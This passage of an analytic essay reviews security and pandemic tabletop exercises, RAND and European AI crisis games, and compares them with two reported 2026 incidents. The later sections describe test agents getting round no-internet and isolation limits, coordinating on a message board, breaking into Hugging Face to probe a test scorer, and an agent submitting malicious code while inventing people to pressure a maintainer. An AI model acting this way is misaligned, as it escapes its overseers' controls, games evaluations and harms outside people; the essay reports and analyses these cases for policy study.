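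The government was buying smallpox vaccine before Dark Winter. The slides shown to the players list a CDC contract for 40 million doses, with the first deliveries due in 2004. The attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed would have alarmed officials anyway. The largest new contract, for 155 million doses, came at the end of November, about two months after the briefing. The exercise may have sped up the purchases, but the evidence doesn't show that it caused them.

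Dark Winter's influence on the decision about who should receive the vaccine is also uncertain. In December 2002 the government announced a voluntary plan to vaccinate up to 10.5 million health and emergency workers. Scientific American reports that the plan relied partly on mock scenarios and mathematical models, and describes Dark Winter as the gravest of the scenarios. But D. A. Henderson, who had founded the Johns Hopkins centre, was by then advising the health secretary, so the centre's views could reach the government without any exercise.

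*Plagues, Public Health, and Politics*, a commentary on the programme, praises the faster production of vaccine as prudent but calls the science behind vaccinating millions of workers "shaky at best". Many health workers declined the vaccine. The number vaccinated was close to the roughly 40,000 first responders Lane had wanted to protect.

Dark Winter's players also received a questionable message about who was behind the attack. In the first meeting, a memo rated Osama bin Laden a less likely culprit than several governments, including Iraq's. In the last, a memo called a defector's claim that Iraq had arranged the attack "highly credible". After the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, inspectors found no stockpile of biological weapons. Nothing shows that the exercise influenced the invasion, but a sponsor who designs an exercise to warn people about one danger can easily make them believe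 in a second one too.

### Lawson's argument about AI

Sean Lawson believes that AI companies are now similarly making a danger look larger or more certain than the evidence supports. He was responding to *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026), which reported that executives were privately preparing for the political aftermath of an AI catastrophe. The executives thought the most likely catastrophe was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, power or water, and many people in the industry expected a major event within six to 12 months.

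Lawson argues that this repeats a thirty-year pattern in cyber policy, in which someone with a stake in the outcome writes a frightening scenario and important people rehearse it. Journalists then report the rehearsal as a sign of danger, assuming that such serious people would not worry without reason. Congress hears that it must act, in a way that suits the scenario's author. Lawson compares these exercises to content marketing. He traces the "day after" label to a 1983 television film about nuclear war, whose success RAND drew on for its exercises.

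Lawson's earlier *Beyond Cyber-Doom* describes how some cybersecurity advocates turned to exaggeration and fear because they felt that nobody was paying attention and believed these would work better than rational discussion. In a later book chapter, he adds that some experts can expect disaster so strongly that they refuse to accept that an incident was not a cyberattack.

Lawson is right that a rehearsal is weak evidence of danger. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI catastrophe is close. Suppose also that a company has a 90% chance of rehearsing for a catastrophe if one is close and a 60% chance if not, because careful companies prepare for unlikely events. News of a rehearsal should then raise the reader's estimate only to about 14% (0.09/0.63). Reports from several companies may add little, since their executives read the same forecasts and talk to one another.

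The evidence for his claim about motives is mixed. Curi reports that the planning mainly focuses on educating members of Congress and that executives want to shape the laws that would follow a disaster. Their companies would have to obey those laws, so the executives have a clear conflict of interest. But they were also preparing privately for a revolt against their own industry, which they would have little reason to publicize. OpenAI also told Curi that it did not treat its scenarios as inevitable. A company can profit from a true warning, so its motive is a reason to look for independent evidence rather than to dismiss the risk.

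### When leaders need persuading

Leaders also neglect real dangers they find hard to picture. Henderson recalled that the major federal meetings on preparedness in the 1990s included police, firefighters and arms control experts but nobody from a hospital or a health department. *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (National Academies, 2005) reports that the country's smallpox vaccine maker had stopped production in 1982. Anyone could have looked up how small the remaining stockpile was, but in Dark Winter former officials had to try to govern with it during a simulated smallpox attack.

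The shortage was real regardless of how fast smallpox spreads, so the exercise persuaded people of at least one true thing. The 1983 film, which President Reagan watched before its broadcast, is a similar case. Lawson reports that Reagan credited the film in his diary with helping to change his views on nuclear war. A diary written at the time is better evidence than an organiser's later memory, although Reagan had other reasons to worry that autumn.

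Fear can also discourage people from acting. *American Blackout*, a 2013 television drama, showed a cyberattack cutting off power across the United States. According to GrECo's *Does Fear Work?*, which summarises a study by Lawson and colleagues of reactions on Twitter, some viewers wanted urgent action while many others felt helpless. An exercise in which every choice fails could affect officials the same way, so organisers who want action should include at least one measure that would help.

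### Event 201 and public trust

Publicity helps an exercise persuade leaders, but it also gives other people material to misuse. Soon after COVID-19 appeared, people claimed that Event 201 had predicted the pandemic or proved that someone had planned it. The organisers replied on 24 January 2020, in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Statement about nCoV and our pandemic exercise*, that they had modelled a fictional pandemic and had explicitly said it was not a prediction. Full Fact's *Event 201 didn’t predict the Covid-19 pandemic* records that they also explained that the scenario's death toll was not a forecast for the new virus.

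The claims continued after the statement. In December 2021 Robert F. Kennedy Jr. cited Event 201 in an interview as evidence that officials had known the pandemic was coming, according to Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation. In 2025 he became head of HHS, the department that had run Crimson Contagion. Science Feedback also reported that an Instagram video in January 2024 presented a 2017 Johns Hopkins scenario, "The SPARS Pandemic 2025–2028", as proof that someone had planned the next pandemic. These cases show that the theories spread widely and lasted for years, but they do not show how much trust health agencies lost because of them.

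The timing of Event 201 can be explained without a conspiracy, because organisers who rehearse pandemics often will sometimes do so just before a real one. The same centre had run Clade X only 17 months earlier, so a pandemic that began at any time between the two exercises would also have come soon after an exercise.

The organisers' answer was accurate, but their disclaimers are somewhat at odds with their methods. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Tabletop Exercises* page now says the scenarios and inputs are fictional, and it lists being "experientially engaging" among the goals of Clade X. In Dark Winter, however, the briefers presented the figure of 13 to 20 infections per patient as historical fact. Organisers who want leaders to act on a scenario's numbers should be willing to defend those numbers afterwards.

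### Checks that separate information from advocacy

**Funding and interests.** Organisers should publish who paid for an exercise, who wrote the scenario and what each of them could gain. Biodefence researchers can gain grants and influence. Ken Alibek, who defended wider smallpox vaccination in Scientific American, worked for a company developing treatments against biological weapons. Critics have loyalties too. Lane, for example, had helped run an eradication programme that relied on finding and isolating patients. Disclosure won't satisfy everyone, since Event 201 named its sponsors and conspiracy theorists used the names.

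A short list of assumptions should accompany the results, with the source and plausible range of every number the results depend on. Someone with no stake in the conclusion should check the list before the exercise begins. An epidemiologist like Lane would probably have objected to the rate of ten. *Scoping the ethical principles of cybersecurity fear appeals* (Dupuis and Renaud, 2020) offers six ethical principles for people who use fear to promote cybersecurity, based on asking researchers, security chiefs and the public what harm using fear could do.

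Players could face the same decision in more than one scenario, such as one where each infected person infects three others and one where each infects ten. Buying more vaccine would probably look sensible in both, because unused doses mainly cost money. Vaccinating millions of people before an attack would look much less sensible with the slower virus.

The Dark Winter briefers never told the players how likely an attack was, so the players could not judge whether a vaccination programme would do more good than harm. The briefers warned that as many as one in 5,000 people might have a serious reaction to the vaccine. At that rate, vaccinating 10.5 million people would harm about 2,100. If the programme would save 100,000 people from serious illness in an attack, the chance of an attack would have to be above about 2% for the programme to do more good than harm. If it would save 10,000, the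 chance would have to be above 21%.

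## The AI exercises run so far

Dark Winter's designers could at least look up how much smallpox vaccine the country had, but designers of AI exercises usually have to invent the AI system, the harm it does and how far it has spread. Their players' conclusions may therefore depend more on the scenario, so it matters for each finding whether the players could have concluded anything else.

RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports that RAND staff have run hundreds of exercises on advanced AI. Most deal with steps towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Other organisers have let players compete in an AI race, tested a procedure for sharing information, or asked officials to discuss several possible futures.

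### RAND's Robot Insurgency

RAND ran its Robot Insurgency exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different people each time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour session for 10 to 16 players in RAND's Day After format. The players act as the cabinet-level committee that advises the US president on security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. Players need no preparation, because RAND wanted a session it could repeat with many kinds of people.

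The researchers expect the US government to make most of its AGI policy in response to crises, because AGI's effects are too uncertain to legislate for in advance. They therefore wanted to know what officials in a crisis would wish they had prepared. Notetakers listened for judgements the players were trying to make, capabilities they lacked, and "playbooks" (response plans written beforehand).

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and intelligence reports describe similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. An expert briefs the players, who discuss options drafted by their fictional staff and recommend a response.

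The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents, programs that pursue tasks without step-by-step instructions, carried out the attack and that nobody controls them. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown. The players revise their advice and critique what they recommended in the first turn. In two of the runs, they also discussed what the government should have done before the crisis.

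Nobody adjudicates this, and the agents escape and spread regardless of what the players recommend in the first turn. Smith and colleagues say they chose to "lean into" loss of control because the harm could be very large, although it is unclear how it would happen. Players were told to assume that, apart from the changes in the scenario, politics, technology and security weaknesses were the same as today's.

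The four groups had 50 players in all, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and other research organisations. In the third run, 11 of the 12 players were analysts, nine of them junior. Only the fourth run was made up entirely of officials. Analysts can notice a missing plan as well as officials can, but their choices are weaker evidence of what a real cabinet would decide.

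### What the players asked for

In every run, the players argued about who was behind the attack because the answer changed what they wanted to do. If China was responsible, they saw an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If AI agents were acting alone, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States would have struggled to mobilise against China while cooperating closely with it.

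The designers had made attribution the main problem of the first turn by hiding the attacker's identity and asking the players how to deal with the uncertainty. Anyone who had read the scenario could have predicted that the players would want to know who did it. The conflict between the responses is more useful to planners because it shows the harm a wrong guess would do. A government that blamed China too early could lose the partner it would need a week later.

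Some measures made sense no matter who was responsible. The players wanted to protect critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be infected, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles.

They also wanted the government to be able to capture a version of the AI system, study it quickly and tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Many pointed out that most people with the necessary skills work for AI companies, so officials might need to partner with those companies. The government would also depend on the owners of infected networks to report what the agents were doing.

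Infrastructure caused more practical difficulty. The players wanted to switch off only the riskiest systems, but they didn't know which ones those were, whether the government could switch them off or how badly doing so would disrupt daily life. They had no better guide than the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors, so they started from that. Some proposed building physical off switches into machines, in case the agents had taken over the software. The groups also wanted backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care.

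All this led to a demand for a detailed plan, written before any crisis, for finding, tracking and shutting down compromised machines. Without one, the players improvised. Every group wanted to counterattack in the second turn. Proposals ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics and would also damage the infrastructure the players were trying to save. Players in two groups disagreed about the public's role. Some thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines themselves, while others feared civilians would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

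Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by the second turn. They may be right, but the designers had decided how far the agents would spread, so the conclusion that preparation is crucial follows largely from the scenario.

Repeating the exercise helped, because only one of the four groups pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the world's telecommunications, on which most of the other proposals depended. If each group has a 25% chance of noticing this problem, at least one of four groups will notice it about 68% of the time (1 − 0.75^4).

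RAND's planned follow-up could provide better evidence than the first four runs. Smith and colleagues planned to rerun the scenario with some of the missing capabilities in place, such as rapid attribution, and to have players criticise draft playbooks. If players who know the attacker's identity still can't agree on a response, the lack of attribution is less of an obstacle than the first groups believed. To make that comparison, RAND would need to keep the scenario unchanged, but it made small changes between the first four runs.

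RAND paid for the work with its own income and money from donors, including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, who have both long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. RAND says donors have no influence on its findings, but they could still affect which subjects it has the money to study.

### The same format with other crises

RAND had run 52 sessions across nine scenarios by October 2025, according to RAND researcher Girven. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". The sessions totaled more than 1,400 player hours, with about 13 players in each.

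*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a crisis scenario that RAND ran six times. It begins with intelligence that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then claims that it has already reached AGI and asks Washington for help.

The players wanted a way to check both claims, which the designers had left unverified. They also disagreed about what to do, and their positions matched their views about AI. Players who mainly feared falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or slow down China's. Those more worried about threats to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

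This makes the choice of players very important. The same scenario may produce a recommendation to race if most of the players are China specialists, and a recommendation to negotiate if most are AI safety researchers. A report on such an exercise should therefore describe its players' views as well as their jobs.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen et al., 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI merely amplifies biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them. Their top priority was better disease surveillance and early warning, which is a safe investment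 because it would help in any pandemic, but is not a finding about AI.

### Three European cabinets

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) and Mila, a Canadian research institute, used the format in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports that 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers in each country. The exercises were meant to give them practical experience of the risks described in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence.

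In this scenario, criminals use FlowGPT, a fictional model from a company that the players' own government has backed and funded, to carry out large-scale cyberattacks. Nobody loses control of an AI system. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone can download this model and run it on their own computers, so the government can no longer solve the problem by putting pressure on one company.

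The designers built several of the dilemmas into this story. A minister who acted against FlowGPT's developer would have to admit that the government had backed a dangerous product and would damage a company it considered a strategic asset. Officials also had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they relied on what the developer chose to tell them. Players proposed using public funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information.

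The most interesting result is that officials spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or an unusually bad month for cybercrime, because nobody had agreed beforehand what would count as a crisis. They wanted clear triggers for when to stop treating events as cybercrime and start treating them as a national crisis. A milder scenario can reveal a gap like this that a catastrophic one hides. Whether there was a crisis is not among the main issues in the Robot Insurgency report, probably because the 26 deaths in that exercise's first briefing settled the question.

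Officials also found that their national agencies had no baseline assessment of how exposed government systems and critical infrastructure were, so they could not decide what to protect first. They thought specific advice to the organisations most at risk would work better than silence or a general warning, though they could not test this in the exercise's format. They disagreed about whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries.

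### Games about an AI race

Players of Intelligence Rising compete against other people, unlike RAND's players, who advise one government while a script controls everyone else. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes it as a board game, typically with four teams representing governments such as China's and the United States' and companies such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. The game takes four to five hours, or about three in a shortened form. Ross Gruetzemacher, one of its creators, told Axios that attempts to shorten it further had failed. He and his colleagues also built an online version but found the in-person game more instructive.

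The teams decide how to develop AI and how to deal with one another, and facilitators work out the results. This is much closer to free play than the Day After format is. In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025) draw on 43 games held over four years. They report that AI races were destabilising and that avoiding catastrophe depended heavily on international cooperation. Teams reached international agreements, but these often came under strain. Cyber operations and unexpected crises could also change the course of a game.

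These findings come from the experience of the three lead facilitators. They know the game well after running it for years, but they also ruled on its results and may best remember the sessions that fitted their expectations. Their most believable findings are about how teams treated each other, such as making and breaking agreements. The finding that AI could advance very fast depends more on the designers' choices about which technologies teams could develop and how quickly.

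Even the teams' behaviour is uncertain evidence of how real governments would behave. Green's role-playing experiments involved short conflicts between a few parties over familiar matters, whereas an AI race lasts years, involves many parties and depends on technology that nobody has yet built.

The AI Futures Project, a research group founded by a former OpenAI employee, runs a similar exercise in which participants play governments, AI companies and the AI systems themselves. A person playing an AI system can conceal its aims, bargain or wait for a better moment, whereas the agents in Robot Insurgency are silent and only spread.

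The group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people to write *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario about the arrival of superhuman AI. The group presents the scenario as its best guess. The exercises may have made the characters' decisions more realistic, but they can't confirm the forecast, because the players worked within the organisers' assumptions about technology. A later exercise that started from *AI 2027* and ended the same way would provide little additional evidence.

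### Testing a procedure

In June 2024, CISA, which runs Cyber Storm, held an exercise with a narrower aim, focused on AI security incidents. More than 50 AI experts from government and industry met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Virginia. According to CISA, the exercise was the federal government's first tabletop with private companies on such incidents. Axios reported in *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024) that OpenAI and Nvidia also took part.

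The incident involved an AI-enabled system, and the players worked through how their organisations would share information and help one another. Participants told Axios that such an attack would need a different playbook from an ordinary hack. A CISA official warned that hackers could use AI to make attacks faster and larger.

CISA then began writing that playbook. It tested a draft in a second exercise with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that were beginning to use AI, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Scale AI, which supplies training data, hosted the exercise. CISA published the finished playbook in January 2025 and has released the scenario from the first exercise.

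CISA credits the two exercises with helping to refine the playbook. The agency is judging its own work, and comparing the draft with the final text would be better evidence. Still, it was sensible to use one exercise to look for problems and another to test a proposed solution. The organisers of the other AI exercises have so far either only planned to do this or not attempted it.

### Discussing futures in Ottawa and Washington

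On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) reports the results.

The organisers described five possible worlds in 2030, and breakout groups discussed the risks and policies in each. In one, AI progress has stalled. In another, AI is powerful but still short of AGI. In the other three, superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) exists and is controlled by rival powers, controlled by a single power, or not controlled at all. The exercise had no successive turns and no umpire, so it was more like a seminar than a rehearsal.

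Cass-Beggs and da Mota chose the scenarios to illustrate neglected risks, not because they considered them the most likely. They included controllable superintelligence, for example, although they called that assumption unlikely to hold. In their second scenario, AI agents can complete programming tasks by 2030 that take an expert several hours or days. That scenario is already out of date, because agents could often do this by late 2026.

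The report lists the participants' own points separately in an appendix. The main text, including the scenarios and many of the policy responses, is adapted from a background paper the participants received before the meeting. That text presents international cooperation as essential in all the superintelligence scenarios, so the participants' agreement on this point is weak evidence that cooperation is essential.

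Participants discussing the stalled scenario argued that the spread of existing AI would transform national security even without new breakthroughs. Those discussing the next scenario worried that heavy automation would make people forget how to do essential work by hand, and proposed a system for reporting AI incidents modelled on aviation safety. Participants also considered a single superintelligence under American control and then under Chinese control. They debated the benefits of American control but saw none in Chinese control, which some called the worst possible outcome. As with Two Moonshots, this difference may reflect who took part more than it reflects the technology.

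Two weeks later, on 8 April, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, held an exercise in Washington about a crisis closer to loss of control. In the scenario, described in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), ambiguous intelligence suggests that a leading AI company may have lost control of a system. Signs of foreign interference follow, and then a report that China may have achieved AGI. Some players represented American agencies such as the CIA, and others represented China.

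One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these events. CISA had published its playbook three months earlier, but it covers sharing information on cyber incidents, not what to do if a company loses control of its own AI system. Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan covering all the possibilities. RAND's players wanted a detailed plan, and his doubt is a reasonable warning that detail may be useful only up to a point.

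### Rehearsals inside AI companies

Companies disclose much less. The rehearsals that Curi reported in October 2026 involved top executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. OpenAI confirmed that its teams "discuss and work through a range of potential scenarios", and Anthropic declined to comment.

The reported scenarios start with a disaster, such as a swarm of AI agents escaping from a company's internal testing environment or someone finding an unexpected way to misuse a model that is already available. The planners then concentrate on politics. They assume that Democrats would gain power in the midterm elections and move quickly to shut down AI, but would face an inexperienced Congress, an economy that depends on building data centres, and open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

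Neither company has published an after-action report, so outsiders can't tell whether staff also practised technical steps such as stopping the agents or warning the authorities. These steps would matter most in the first hours, and no player in a RAND session could perform them. If the companies rehearse only the political aftermath, they omit the part of the response that only they control.

The table compares the main exercises. "Fixed" means that the organisers wrote the course of events beforehand.

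| Exercise | Players | Course of events | Opposing players | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency, 2025 | 50 officials and analysts in four runs | Fixed, two turns | No | Report; reruns planned |
| European sessions, reported in 2026 | 15 to 20 senior officials in each of three countries | Fixed, two turns | No | Report |
| Intelligence Rising, 2020 to 2024 | Usually four teams | Depends on players and facilitators | Yes | Journal article |
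| AI Futures Project | People playing governments, companies and AI systems | Depends on players and facilitators | Yes | Used in writing *AI 2027* |
| CISA, 2024 | Government and industry experts | One incident in several stages | Not reported | Playbook |
| Ottawa, 2025 | About 30 officials, researchers and industry representatives | Five fixed futures, no turns | No | Report |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, reported in 2026 | Company executives and staff | Not public | Not public | Not public |

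### What recurs, and where it came from

Players in very different exercises asked for similar things, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. RAND researchers designed many of the sessions, and Gregory Smith is an author of all three American reports. RAND also asks players which capabilities and plans they lack, so every session will produce a list of them. Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) likewise recommend more government expertise on AI, stronger infrastructure and further wargames in *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, but they also work with RAND, so this is not independent confirmation.

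The finding about infrastructure is the most convincing. American and European players both tried to decide what to protect first and discovered that they had no adequate list of what was most exposed. They found the gap by attempting a task, as the players in Crimson Contagion did when they requested ventilators. The gap is not new, however, since RAND's players said in 1995 that the government should assess its vulnerabilities.

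Governments' dependence on AI companies for technical information also came up in Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots and the European sessions. The designers prompted it each time by including an AI system or a claim that officials could not verify. But officials can measure the dependence directly by asking how many government staff could examine an unfamiliar model within a few days, and whether its developer would have to give them access.

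Having opposing players matters most for findings about cooperation with China. In every run of RAND's Robot Insurgency, players said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital against the AI agents and wanted a back channel set up in advance. Nobody played China, so nobody could refuse, demand something in return or suspect a trick. In Intelligence Rising, another team can do all three, and facilitators saw agreements come under strain. RAND's sessions therefore show that Americans would want cooperation, and the competitive games give some idea of how it might fail.

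### Which recommendations have been adopted

CISA's playbook is the clearest example of an AI exercise contributing to a tangible result. One organisation could write it alone, as with the draft law that came out of Cygnus. CISA was responsible for the problem, ran the exercises and published the playbook.

The other organisers mostly address their recommendations to "the US government" or to governments in general. Neither RAND's lists of capabilities and playbooks nor the priorities from the European sessions include deadlines or specify which agencies are responsible. A research institute can suggest which government department should act, even though it cannot give that department orders. The Privy Council Office helped to run the Ottawa meeting, so it was better placed to assign work afterwards, but the published recommendations are addressed to governments collectively.

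Some of the measures players wanted already exist or are under discussion, largely for reasons unrelated to the exercises. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023 to test models independently of their developers, well before officials in the European sessions asked for that kind of capacity. In the US Congress, members of both parties have backed a proposal to require a kill switch on advanced AI systems, and Curi reports some industry support. Robot Insurgency's players wanted a related ability to shut down infected machines and infrastructure selectively, but no published document links the proposal to their exercise. Experts also question whether anyone could switch off all AI systems, and a switch held by developers would not work on copies of a model that people had already downloaded.

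## AI exercises compared with the incidents of 2026

Two incidents in July 2026 gave the designers of AI exercises their first real cases for comparison. In one, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. In the other, an agent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

A fair comparison has to use scenarios written before the July incident. Four published exercises on cyberattacks or loss of control qualify: RAND's Robot Insurgency, the European sessions, the Institute for Security and Technology's exercise in Washington, and a French one from February 2025. The company rehearsals that Curi described included a swarm of agents escaping from internal testing, but Curi reported them only in October, so the companies may have based that scenario on the July incident.

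### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, announced on 16 July 2026 that intruders had entered part of its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but that the company did not know which model they used or whose they were.

The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was measuring how well several models, chiefly an unreleased research model, could attack computer systems. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with one another, but they got around both restrictions. Two staff members of METR, an AI testing organisation, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. Their METR report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*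 (2026), counts about 1,200 agents on an improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

OpenAI missed several earlier signs. According to OpenAI, an internal team noticed an agent using a message board and unauthorised internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents in a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team found a serious compromise and repaired the damage, but the leaders of the response did not realise how significant the message board was. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day. They broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

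On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Another alarm two days later led OpenAI's staff to the agents. On 20 July the two companies compared what they had found. Some of the stolen login credentials matched, and Hugging Face had found a network name belonging to OpenAI during its investigation. Attribution therefore took nine days from the start of the main attack, and each company held part of the evidence.

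It took more than six weeks to establish why the agents had carried out the attack. In July, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) said that the agents were after the answers to their test. But METR found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they believed it would reject an answer obtained by cheating. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

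OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the agents' search for answers, but agrees that many were still continuing the attack days after they had the answers. METR's explanation is probably right, because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. But they had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable.

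The agents also rarely gave up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board.

Officials became involved after the attack was over. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement. According to Reuters' *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue* (2026), Michael Kratsios, the president's technology adviser, was monitoring the situation by 23 July. The FBI declined to tell The National (2026) whether OpenAI had informed it. The Los Angeles Times reported that California's attorney general announced an investigation and that the state sued OpenAI on 16 November.

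The companies handled the practical response. Hugging Face removed the intruders and replaced its credentials. OpenAI stopped the tests, and by 23 July it had reported shutting down all work involving that family of research models. Six days later it found and shut down another version that was still running. It has since restricted internet access during tests and increased its monitoring of agents' reasoning. In August OpenAI also paused some internal work on its next model, Astra, until it had stronger security, according to Fortune (2026).

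### The UK AI Security Institute's test

On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems, and staff ended all the test runs within about an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. They had run cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models, deliberately leaving internet access open and turning off the developers' misuse filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

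In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no real-world harm, but it judged that several cases had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

Attribution was almost immediate because AISI was running the agents and had the records. Noticing the problem took longer. The agents' actions began on 25 July, but nobody was watching the tests as they ran, so general security monitoring detected them. AISI, a government body, then investigated its own test. It informed GitHub, which the agents had used, and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left there. It also planned an outside review by METR.

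The agents were trying to complete their task. In some runs, faulty instructions made them believe that no permitted solution existed, but an agent also misbehaved in runs without this fault. At first, AISI could not tell to what extent the agents thought the situation was fictional. When it later replayed the scenario and told Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person, the rate of attacks did not fall. In its own October assessment, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

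AISI's staff must now justify internet access for each test, check that the task can be solved as intended and monitor the agents in real time. They have also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. AISI made these changes after its own incident. OpenAI had announced its role in the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before the agents in AISI's test began acting against real targets. This real and widely reported warning did not lead AISI to close its internet access, although four days is a short time to change a routine.

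### How the scenarios compare

The table judges the four exercises together. "Partly" again means right only in outline.

| Feature | Hugging Face break-in | AISI's test | Earlier exercises | Anticipated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tasks that may have been impossible | A hard task, sometimes with faulty instructions | Large cyberattacks or ambiguous intelligence | No |
| Setting | Safety testing at a company | Safety testing at a government institute | One began with a possible loss of control at an AI company | Partly |
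| Motive | Learning how a test was scored | Completing the task | Criminal, political or unknown | No |
| Scale | Mainly two companies' systems | A software project and a few people | Possible national crises | No |
| Discovery | The victim noticed first | The tester noticed after three days | RAND's players expected to rely on network owners | Partly |
| Attribution | Nine days | Almost immediate | A central problem; RAND's players wanted a way to trace an AI agent's origin or owner | Yes |
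| Decision-makers | Company staff | Institute staff and a project maintainer | Mostly ministers and senior officials | No |
| Response | Stop the tests, replace credentials, shut down the model | Stop the tests, remove the agents' work | Players wanted selective shutdowns and fast analysis of the AI | Partly |

Smith and colleagues report that some players in every run of Robot Insurgency argued that defenders would need AI to resist AI-enabled attacks. They were right. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, a task that would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, and a model of this kind had been part of the threat in the European scenario.

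It is unclear whether any exercise improved the response. OpenAI had taken part in CISA's June 2024 exercise on sharing information about AI incidents, and OpenAI and Hugging Face shared details within a day of OpenAI suspecting its own agents. They might have done so anyway, and no published account links their cooperation to the exercise or to the playbook that followed.

### Dependence on developers

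Players in Robot Insurgency and the European sessions expected governments to depend on AI companies for information, and the Hugging Face incident supports that expectation. OpenAI chose the dates and questions that METR could examine. These excluded the warning signs in May, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its response. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from METR's report, although METR took no payment and says any important cuts are marked. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents. Members of Congress have demanded key records with little success, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

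The law did not fill this gap. California requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but a state emergency official said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena write that three of the four types of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Officials in the European sessions had asked for agreed thresholds, but California already had one and it was too high to cover this incident.

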